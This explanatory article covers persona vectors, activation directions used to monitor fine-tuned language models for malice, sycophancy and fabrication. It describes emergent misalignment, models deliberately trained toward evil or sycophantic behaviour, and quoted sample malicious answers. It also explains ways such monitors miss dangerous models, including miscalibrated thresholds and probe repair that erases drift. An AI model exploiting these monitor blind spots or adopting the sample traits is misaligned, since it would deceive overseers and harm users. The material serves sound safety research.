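# Testing persona vectors on models fine-tuned to be malicious, sycophantic or prone to fabrication

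## What persona vectors are and why they need models with a known trait

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers use to track a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or fabrication (making up facts and stating them with confidence). If measuring activity along this direction reliably reveals the trait, a developer could do so at intervals during training and notice that a model is turning malicious without reading thousands of its answers. To test this, researchers deliberately train models toward a known trait and check whether the measurements show it.

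### Fine-tuning, activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Much of the research on persona vectors uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices that add a correction to them.

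Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. For each token, the model passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies mid-sized open models in which this vector has 3,584 or 4,096 entries.

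A list of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and in such a space one can talk about directions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper with a readable account of the mechanics, describe the residual stream as organised around directions that stand for something. Dropping a perpendicular from the activation onto one of these directions gives a single number, which reflects how strongly that something is present. If **h** is the activation and **v** the persona vector, the reading is

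$$r = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

In two dimensions, **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (1, 0) give a reading of 3. The 4 has no effect because it lies at right angles to **v**. The reading measures only the part of **h** that lies along **v**, whatever caused it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while the reading measures its activations, so it isn't obvious that fine-tuning should change the reading. Beckmann and Butlin point out a simple way it can. A LoRA correction can learn to add the same vector to the residual stream every time the model runs. If that vector is α**v**, a multiple of the persona vector, then fine-tuning has shifted the activations along the trait direction, and the reading rises by α‖**v**‖ on every prompt. This is the best case for a monitor, but a given fine-tune may not work this way.

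### Trait, persona and style

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models and that recent papers use the word interchangeably with trait, role and character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable profile that one can recognise across conversations and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. In that sense, a persona includes many traits, but a persona vector normally tracks just one.

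A trait is a lasting tendency in how a model responds. *Steering at the Source* (2026) begins its definition of the "evil" trait with "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". Style covers features of wording and tone, such as formality, warmth or length, which can change while the trait stays the same.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrate malice with a question about what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash. Here are three possible answers to it:

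- Malicious and polite: "I'd gently suggest keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Should your neighbour ask, you might mention that you saw the cleaner nearby."
- Malicious and rude: "Keep the cash, obviously. Dump the empty wallet on the doorstep and let the idiot blame the cleaner."
- Harmless and rude: "You seriously need to ask? It isn't yours. Give it back, all of it, and stop wasting my time."

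A vector that tracked malice would give a high reading on both malicious answers and a low one on the answer that returns the money, while a vector that tracked rudeness would give a high reading on both rude answers. If a researcher compared only malicious, rude answers with harmless, polite ones, both vectors would pass the test, because each would give high readings on the first kind of answer and low readings on the second.

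Human readers and judge models can distinguish malice from rudeness if told to. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They excluded answers that were merely rude or wrong. A persona vector has no such rule built in, so it may mix malice with rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked persona vectors through the original training of an open model and found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel. They suspect that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined.

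### Where the method came from

The arithmetic behind persona vectors dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used it to steer a model, that is, to change what it writes. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference back in while the model was writing. The model then turned a sentence that opened with hatred into a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, made the model write about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it.

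A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave equal weight to reading a model's representations and controlling them. It proposed finding directions for concepts such as honesty and using them to monitor a model, for instance for lying.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs and covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination (their word for fabrication). Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so that everything except the behaviour would cancel out in the subtraction. The effects varied by trait. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from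 0.54 to 0.78, but adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors under that name in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team contrasted a model's activations when prompted to exhibit a trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination but also for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues reused the procedure for 240 traits in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They explain that another AI model writes the opposing prompts, which makes it easy to produce a vector for almost any trait you can describe. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues summarise Chen's main result as a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector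 and how much the model then expresses the trait. They add that Chen's team proposed using the vectors on training data too, to flag suspicious datasets before training.

The drawback is that a malicious answer and a kind one differ in nearly everything when a model writes them freely, whereas Panickssery's pairs differed by a single letter. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, format and framing, so the resulting direction may encode those artefacts rather than the intended concept. Averaging over many answers removes accidental differences, but not those that always accompany the trait. For example, if a model told to be evil always sneers, the vector will also encode sneering.

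### What the monitor is for

The main reason to want such a monitor is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jan Betley discovered it by accident. He was fine-tuning a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he asked it about its alignment, and it replied that it was misaligned. In follow-up work, the model expressed anti-human views and gave violent advice on questions that had nothing to do with code. Versions the team trained on secure code did not do this.

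Training data can make a model dangerous without looking dangerous itself. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and as the errors became more severe, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The usual training statistics also give little warning. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and it missed 47% of the dangerous models. Testing behaviour directly works better, but repeating the tests every few training steps takes far more computation than reading activations.

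### Why researchers train the trait in

Testing a monitor requires models whose traits are already known, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rising reading is a real detection or a false alarm. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to fine-tune a model to show a specific behaviour and then see whether an interpretability tool can recover it. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

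Telling a model to be evil would be a quicker way to test a persona vector, but the test would be nearly circular because the vector itself comes from prompts that tell the model to be evil. A high reading could reflect either malice or the instruction to play a part. A fine-tuned model answers an ordinary question without any such instruction, so the instruction can't explain a high reading.

Role-play also makes the label less certain, because a model that gives a villain's answer when the user asked for a villain is arguably just being obedient. Lie-detection research has the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many of eight earlier detectors failed to flag falsehoods reliably when the model was playing a character who believed them, and that all eight failed at least one test for spurious cues. *Did you lie?* (2026) accordingly treats how researchers instil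 lying as a key dimension of the evaluation, and tests detectors on both prompted and trained lying.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that a trained-in tendency behaves differently from a prompted one. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) told one model to act paranoid, and it gave a thin performance that it kept interrupting with disclaimers about being an AI. They also fine-tuned models to pick the suspicious option in everyday scenarios by outputting a single digit. When later asked whether people were trying to harm it, a fine-tuned model described a boss giving it the silent treatment and friends spreading rumours, with no disclaimer. This comparison rests on sample outputs, and Milano and Marocco did not look at activations, so it leaves open whether the two tendencies also look different inside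 the model.

Fine-tuning doesn't always instill the intended trait, so researchers have to measure the "known" trait rather than assume it. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a dataset of number sequences that its creators had designed to cause emergent misalignment, and it caused almost none. Su and colleagues got near-zero misalignment from incorrect advice, and much more from answers written in an explicitly evil character. Another model wrote those evil answers when prompted to be evil, so the fine-tuned model may well have learned the character's manner of speaking along with the malice, even though it runs without the role prompt.

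### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor that sorts models into dangerous and safe has a false negative rate, the share of dangerous models it misses, and a false positive rate, the share of safe models it flags. Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor that used a single evil persona vector on 468 checkpoints (snapshots of models saved during fine-tuning). They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 met that threshold. The monitor missed 8 of these, a false negative rate of 3.7%, and flagged 64 of the 251 safe checkpoints, a false positive rate of 25.5%.

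The false alarm rate matters more when dangerous checkpoints are rare. Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the same error rates would produce around 250 false alarms and about 10 real ones, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, since a lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The evil vector's AUROC was 0.939. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases if its threshold doesn't suit the models being tested. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a different monitor, which combined seven traits, on LoRA runs and then applied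 it to models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

With trained models and error measures in hand, one can put three questions to a persona vector:

1. Does the reading rise with the trait? A model that has become malicious should give a higher reading on the malice vector than it did before fine-tuning.
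2. Does the reading predict the change? This asks for more than a rise. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model the same false facts in two ways, and persona vectors picked up the falsehood in both sets of training data at similar levels, although one set made the model more misaligned than the other.
3. Does the reading stay still when only the style changes? The rude neighbour who says to hand back the wallet should not set off the alarm.

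## How a persona vector is extracted and read

To extract a persona vector, researchers need a written description of the trait, a model that will act out the trait when told to, and a second model to judge whether it did. Chen's team developed this method, and later groups mostly copy it with small changes. Because of these changes, two groups monitoring the same model for the same trait can get different readings.

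### From a description to a direction

*Steering at the Source* and other later papers describe the procedure as follows:

1. Write five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message). One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to suppress the trait.
2. Put 20 questions to the model under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The questions leave room for the trait, as the one about the neighbour's wallet does for malice.
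3. Have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard the responses that don't fit. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of responses only if the trait-showing one scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50.
4. Record the residual stream at every token of each remaining response, and average over the tokens.
5. Average again over all the trait-showing responses, do the same for the contrasting ones, and subtract.
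6. Repeat the subtraction at several layers and choose one.

In symbols, the persona vector at layer ℓ is

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_\ell - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_\ell$$

where the first term is the mean activation over trait-showing responses and the second is the mean over the contrasting ones.

Without the judge in step 3, a model that refused to play the villain would fill the "evil" side with refusals, and the vector would partly point toward refusing. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so they had no evil answers from which to compute the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded incoherent text, because they worked with partially trained models that could barely write. These models don't follow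 system prompts either, so the researchers described a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet.

Nghiem and colleagues combined ten system prompts with 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the model would start to answer, without generating any responses. This takes much less compute, but there is no response to judge, so the vector contrasts two instructions whether or not the model would have obeyed them.

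The wording of the prompts seems to matter less for steering than for reading. In *PERSONA* (2026), models of different sizes wrote the opposed prompts for Llama 3 8B, and a personality benchmark scored the steered model. It scored 8.93 with prompts from a 1-billion-parameter model and 9.28 with prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. Simply prompting for the personality scored 8.39. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 of their prompts while keeping their meaning and intensity. The new vectors had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.) Their seven-trait monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.984 instead of 0.989. But at the old alarm threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%, so anyone who rewrites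 the prompts should set the threshold again.

The last step is choosing a layer. Chen's team searched every fourth layer for the one where adding the vector changed behaviour most. According to *Steering at the Source*, they chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. The same paper reports that the evil vector's direction changes gradually through the early layers, shifts sharply at one attention layer and then stays nearly constant. It attributes this pattern to a few attention heads that several personas share. The best layer depends on the model. Zeng and colleagues most often got the best steering at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B but at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

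For a monitor, it would make more sense to choose the layer whose readings best predict how strongly the model expresses the trait, as *Neural Transparency* (2025) did. That layer can differ from the one where steering works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations at earlier layers but respond to steering only in late ones. In practice, choosing the layer by steering may weaken the monitor only slightly. Nghiem and colleagues chose their layers this way, then rebuilt the monitor at four candidate layers per model. The chosen layer had the highest AUROC in all four models, and in Llama and Gemma the choice made almost no difference.

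### Reading and drift

To take a reading, researchers run the model on a set of test questions, average its activations at the chosen layer and project the average onto the vector, using the earlier formula with this average in place of a single activation. The drift is the reading after fine-tuning minus the reading before, on the same questions:

$$D = r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}} = \frac{(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

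Suppose that activations had only three entries and that the persona vector were (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The model's mean activation is (1, 0, 2) before fine-tuning and (4, 4, 2) afterwards. Then

$$r_{\text{before}} = \frac{1\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 0}{5} = 0.6, \qquad r_{\text{after}} = \frac{4\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 0}{5} = 5.6$$

and the drift is 5.0.

Suppose fine-tuning had changed only the third entry, from 2 to 200. The reading would stay at 0.6 because the vector has a zero in that position. If the third entry represented a form of malice that the extraction prompts never brought out, the monitor would not detect it.

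The reading can also rise when a model hasn't become more malicious. A shift from (1, 0, 2) to (6, 0, 2) raises it from 0.6 to 3.6, because the shift has a component along the persona vector even though it points in a different direction. If the first entry stood for bluntness, a model that had only become blunter would show a drift of 3.0 toward malice.

Drift also doesn't measure where the model started. If a model started at (4, 4, 2) and further training left it there, its drift would be zero however malicious it was. Nghiem and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when a monitor they had calibrated on runs that began from healthy models failed on runs that began from a misaligned one. Recalibrating the monitor did not restore a comparable balance between misses and false alarms.

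### Where to read, what to ask and which units to use

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) lists three places to take the activation: the last token of the prompt, the first token of the response, and the average over the whole response. Chen's method uses the average over the response, which covers what the model actually does. But a fine-tuned model and its starting model write different answers, and activations depend on the text as well as on the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues passed their wrong answers through a model that they had not yet fine-tuned, and within each subject the dishonesty reading tended to rise as the answers became more wrong. Because the model was the same throughout, the change in the reading came from the text alone. Drift measured on response tokens therefore combines a change in the model with a change in what it wrote.

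At the last prompt token the model has not written anything yet, so this problem does not arise. The reading also takes little compute, because the model only has to process the prompt. Nghiem and colleagues chose this position partly to make the monitor less sensitive to models that behave differently when under evaluation. But the reading then depends on a single token, and training may affect that token more than others. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, to recover information about who wrote a text. Probes applied to activations from the text itself worked almost equally well before and after post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant). Probes at the final position, where the answer forms, did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of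 texts, even when they were trained afresh on the post-trained model. Authorship is not a character trait, so this result is only weak evidence about persona vectors.

When Nghiem and colleagues reduced their last-token monitor to a single honesty direction, it missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The evil vector, read on response tokens and fed into the same type of regression, missed 14.7%. The two monitors differed in both the trait they tracked and the tokens they read. Either difference could explain the gap, so the results don't settle which token position is better.

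A drift is only meaningful if both models answer identical questions, because a question can change the reading by itself. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked 50 neutral questions with no system prompt. Nghiem and colleagues used 115, ranging from how a neural network learns to what to do about loneliness. If a model's malice reading rises on a question about its favourite music, the question is unlikely to be the cause. A question like the one about the wallet gives the trait more opportunity to appear, but is also more likely to affect the reading. When Sun and Zhang had a model play economic games, the games in which an instruction to be altruistic produced more altruistic answers also gave higher readings on the altruism vector.

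The 115 prompts are not all equally neutral. Fifteen are adversarial, and one of those is a demand that the model just say yes, which comes close to a test of sycophancy.

The low end of the scale is hard to interpret too. Sun and Zhang got similar readings whether they told the model to be selfish or gave it no instruction at all. They suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. In the second case, a low altruism reading would not be evidence of selfishness.

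A raw drift of 5.0 means little by itself, because typical activations are far larger in some models than in others. Activation length varied by a factor of about 80 across the models that Nghiem and colleagues compared, so they divided the drift by the length of the starting model's mean activation. In the example, that length is √5, or about 2.2, and the scaled drift is 5.0/√5, which is also about 2.2. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues divided by the within-class standard deviation, which measures how much readings vary among answers of the same kind. If that deviation were 2, a drift of 5.0 would be 2.5 standard deviations and would stand out clearly, but if it were 10, the same drift would be half a standard deviation and hard to distinguish from noise.

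Scaling by activation length makes different models easier to compare. Scaling by the spread is better for comparing traits, because *Neural Transparency* found that scales differed greatly between traits even after dividing by the length of each vector. Neither method converts a drift into an amount of bad behaviour. Doing so requires fine-tuned models whose behaviour researchers have measured separately.

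### The steering check

To check a persona vector, researchers usually add it to the model's activations while the model writes, and see whether the trait appears. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer and c sets the strength as a fraction of it. In the three-entry example, adding 5 units along the vector turns (1, 0, 2) into (4, 4, 2), exactly where fine-tuning took the model. The reading at that layer has to rise by the amount added, whatever the vector means, so only the change in behaviour counts as evidence.

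Passing this check shows that the direction influences the trait. The effect can be large. When Sun and Zhang gave a model $100 to share with another player, steering it toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran controls with random and shuffled vectors, which help rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.

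Steering tests whether adding the vector produces the trait, but a monitor needs the reading to be high only when the trait is present. For example, adding a vector that is half malice and half rudeness would make a model both malicious and rude, so the vector would pass a steering test in which the judge scores only malice. Used as a monitor, the same vector would wrongly flag a model that is only rude.

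In practice, persona vectors also change things other than the target trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested steered models on several safety benchmarks and concluded that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Steering mostly made the models safer in these tests, except when Llama was steered on sycophancy. *Steering at the Source* found that strong steering toward a trait quickly makes the text incoherent. It attributes this to the residual stream, which also carries knowledge and other content unrelated to the persona. The damage hardly showed on a standard knowledge test, where scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination.

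There is also evidence that the best direction for steering generally differs from the best one for reading. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions for three concepts in three models, and the best steering and reading directions differed in every model. The best steering direction was closer to the plain difference of means, which is how persona vectors are built. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a starker difference for hallucination. One direction separated real from fake items perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but the direction used to intervene on the behaviour reached only about 0.7.

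The check also depends on whether the judge scores the model's words or its actions. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As they increased the steering, the model's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only half. In a game about trusting someone after a betrayal, steering toward forgiveness made the model talk more about rebuilding confidence but send less money. A judge that scores only the wording will therefore accept a vector that makes the model sound more forgiving, even if the model doesn't act that way.

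A vector that fails the steering check may still work as a monitor. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but pushed the model the opposite way when added. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that a wider gap between the positive and negative activations was not associated with better steering.

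One can test a persona vector's reading directly on trait-showing and contrasting answers that were not used to extract the vector. The vectors of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 1. But if the held-out answers come from the same kind of opposed prompts as the vector, they also carry the same accompanying style, so a perfect score can't show whether the vector tracks the trait or the style.

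### An audit of 53 traits

In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues published the broadest use of the steering check to date, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and again at full strength, and sorted the traits into three groups:

- **Natural** traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it.
- **Steerable** traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points.
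- **Intractable** traits started below 70 and gained less than that, or gave no usable vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (no vector for evil) |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
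| Work as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Encouragingly, sycophancy and hallucination, which developers would want to monitor, were steerable in both models. Many of the other traits barely responded. A trait that already scores above 70 has little room to rise, so a small gain is weak evidence about the quality of its vector. Developers would worry about a fall in traits such as empathy or trustworthiness, but the audit did not systematically test steering in the negative direction.

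Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B on two traits at once, trying all 171 pairs of the general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and each trait weakened the other in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits. So the vectors don't act independently during steering, but these results don't show how far one trait would raise the reading for another.

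The labels are rough. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model, and the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. The audit also didn't test random and shuffled vectors, which would help separate the effect of the trait from the effect of any strong steering. Zeng and colleagues state that successful steering does not mean a vector is the unique or complete representation of its trait.

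After the standard recipe failed to produce an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a less guarded fine-tune of the model. When they added this vector to the original model, it gave evil answers, though it still refused some of the time. The original model evidently had an evil direction that the standard recipe could not find, and this direction was similar enough to the fine-tune's for the vector to work in both models.

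### Whether a vector outlasts the training it monitors

A monitor needs the same kind of transfer in reverse, from the starting model to later checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues extract their vectors once, from the starting model, and use them at every later checkpoint. This only works if the trait stays in roughly the same direction in the model's activations while the weights change.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the best reason to expect a persona vector to keep working after further training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the original training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. For some traits, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training. Evil reached its full steering effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from these early checkpoints could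 still steer the finished assistant, after all the remaining training and three stages of post-training. Post-training made the model express evil and sycophancy less, mainly at the stage where it learns from human-style preferences between answers, but did not erase the directions.

However, the directions did turn during training, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance, which *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* puts at about 0.02 for a model with 2,304 dimensions. It was enough for steering but would be a poor basis for a reading. If a model moved 5 units along the new direction, the projection onto the old vector would be only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Most of the turning happened early in training, so a short fine-tune of a finished model should cause much less of it. Evil, the trait that matters most here, was an exception in the replication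 on a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

A vector can also be too narrow from the start. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil through a character description, a dialogue and a story, and tested the vector from each on all three formats. Steering raised the evil score by about 10 to 13 points on average, with a statistically significant effect in eight of the nine combinations. But each method brought out different facets of the trait. They also sorted the evil answers by motive, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's scheme: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout training, while harm for pleasure became more common early on. A vector built from such answers may give a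 weak reading for a model that has learned to hurt people for a cause, even if the judge would score both kinds of answer as evil.

Studies of probes have found mixed results on how long a fixed direction keeps working as training continues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model still worked on a successor trained by distillation (on another model's outputs), even though the internal representations had rotated. According to its review of earlier work, tools built on a base model often work on the chat version, with exceptions. But in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs tested. The main LoRA runs of Nghiem and colleagues lasted only about 120 steps, so their success with fixed vectors doesn't show that the vectors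 would still work after a much longer run.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* restored the probes with an affine map, a matrix and a constant shift that together convert the new activations into the old coordinates. Fitting the map requires only both models' activations on the same texts, with no labels. This repair works well for a probe that distinguishes between texts, but it can erase the drift that a monitor is meant to detect. An ordinary least-squares fit chooses the constant shift so that the converted activations have the same average as the old ones. The measured drift on those texts is then exactly zero, even if fine-tuning has made the model more malicious on all of them.

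## How models are trained toward a chosen trait

A persona vector starts from a written description of a trait, and so do most of the models that researchers use to test it. The most direct method is to have a strong model write thousands of answers in character and then fine-tune another model on them. In character training, developers try to change how an assistant behaves by default, partly with texts that the assistant writes about itself. A less direct method is to fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of harm, such as bad medical advice, which can make it malicious in general. The method determines what the model learns besides the trait, and therefore how hard the test is for the vector.

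### Answers written in character

Su and colleagues trained models toward the three traits that persona vectors most often track. They took questions on health, careers and car maintenance from data that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had published with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-5 answered the unchanged questions under a fixed system prompt, as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. It wrote 6,000 answers for each combination of trait and domain, or 54,000 in all. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers for three epochs (passes through the data). They added no reinforcement learning or other safety training, so any change in behaviour had to come from these examples. In a variant, they trained the models to show the trait only after a trigger phrase.

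In one training question, a user asks whether discomfort in the right ankle after cold showers could be a sign of poor circulation. GPT-5 answered it in all three characters:

- As the evil assistant, it gloats over "the sweet prospect of your body's betrayal", lists some plausible causes and recommends letting the problem get worse.
- As the sycophantic assistant, it praises the user's intelligence in almost every sentence, but explains correctly that cold narrows the blood vessels and suggests seeing a doctor.
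- As the hallucinating assistant, it diagnoses an invented condition called "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommends enchanted copper anklets.

Because the question is the same each time, its topic can't explain why the resulting models differ. But the answers also differ in tone, and some show only part of the trait. The user with the sore ankle has said nothing false, so the sycophantic answer flatters them heavily but has no mistake to agree with. A model could learn this example perfectly and still correct users who are wrong.

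Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to be sycophantic with a different kind of example. In one, a user called David says he believes that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor, and the answer agrees but hardly flatters him. Both datasets are called sycophancy, but this one mostly teaches agreement while the other mostly teaches praise, so a vector that works on models trained on one may not work on models trained on the other.

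Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward the high and low ends of five ordinary personality traits, using 10,000 dialogues for each end of each trait. They then interviewed the models with a standard questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Llama scored 4.24 on agreeableness before training, 4.69 after training toward the high end and 1.33 after training toward the low end. A "personality vector" is a difference between two models' weights, not between activations. The team added this difference back at 0.1 to 2 times its normal strength to make models with agreeableness scores from 1.1 to 4.9. These models would suit a test of persona vectors well, because a good reading should fall when the trait weakens as well as rise when it strengthens.

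### How far the trait carries over

A model that learned a trait from health questions should show it on other subjects too. Su and colleagues trained each model on one domain, tested it on the others, and had GPT-4.1-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. All three traits carried over in both models, but sycophancy and hallucination scored much higher than evil. One possible reason is that a question about brake pads gives a model an easy chance to flatter the user or invent facts, but little chance to express hatred of humanity. The judge's definition of evil is also strict, since it requires malice and hatred as well as harm.

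Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar difference between sycophancy and unsafe advice. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with 2,048 examples as the standard amount. The unsafe examples give dangerous advice on medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a new skateboarder to start on big flights of stairs without protective gear. A judge model counted an answer as unsafe if it could get someone hurt, whether or not it sounded malicious. The share of such answers inside the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, turned out to predict the share in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$:

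$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of questions in its training domain would give them to about 62% of questions in the other domain. A model that gave them to 50% in its training domain would give them to about 31% in the other.

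For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that had learned to agree with false legal claims agreed about as often with false claims about finance, security or sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less. For its spread from extreme sports to medicine, the slope was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of the five models and 0.16 in the fifth, OLMo-3-7B. When a model was left out of the fit, the line predicted its behaviour better for sycophancy than for unsafe advice, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 against 0.67.

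Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so a model trained less also learned the trait less well in the domain it was trained on. For unsafe advice, the choice of which layers to train did change the slope. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Researchers could use this to make two models that give equally bad medical advice, one of which is much safer on other subjects. A monitor for a lasting trait should give these two models different readings.

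### Character training

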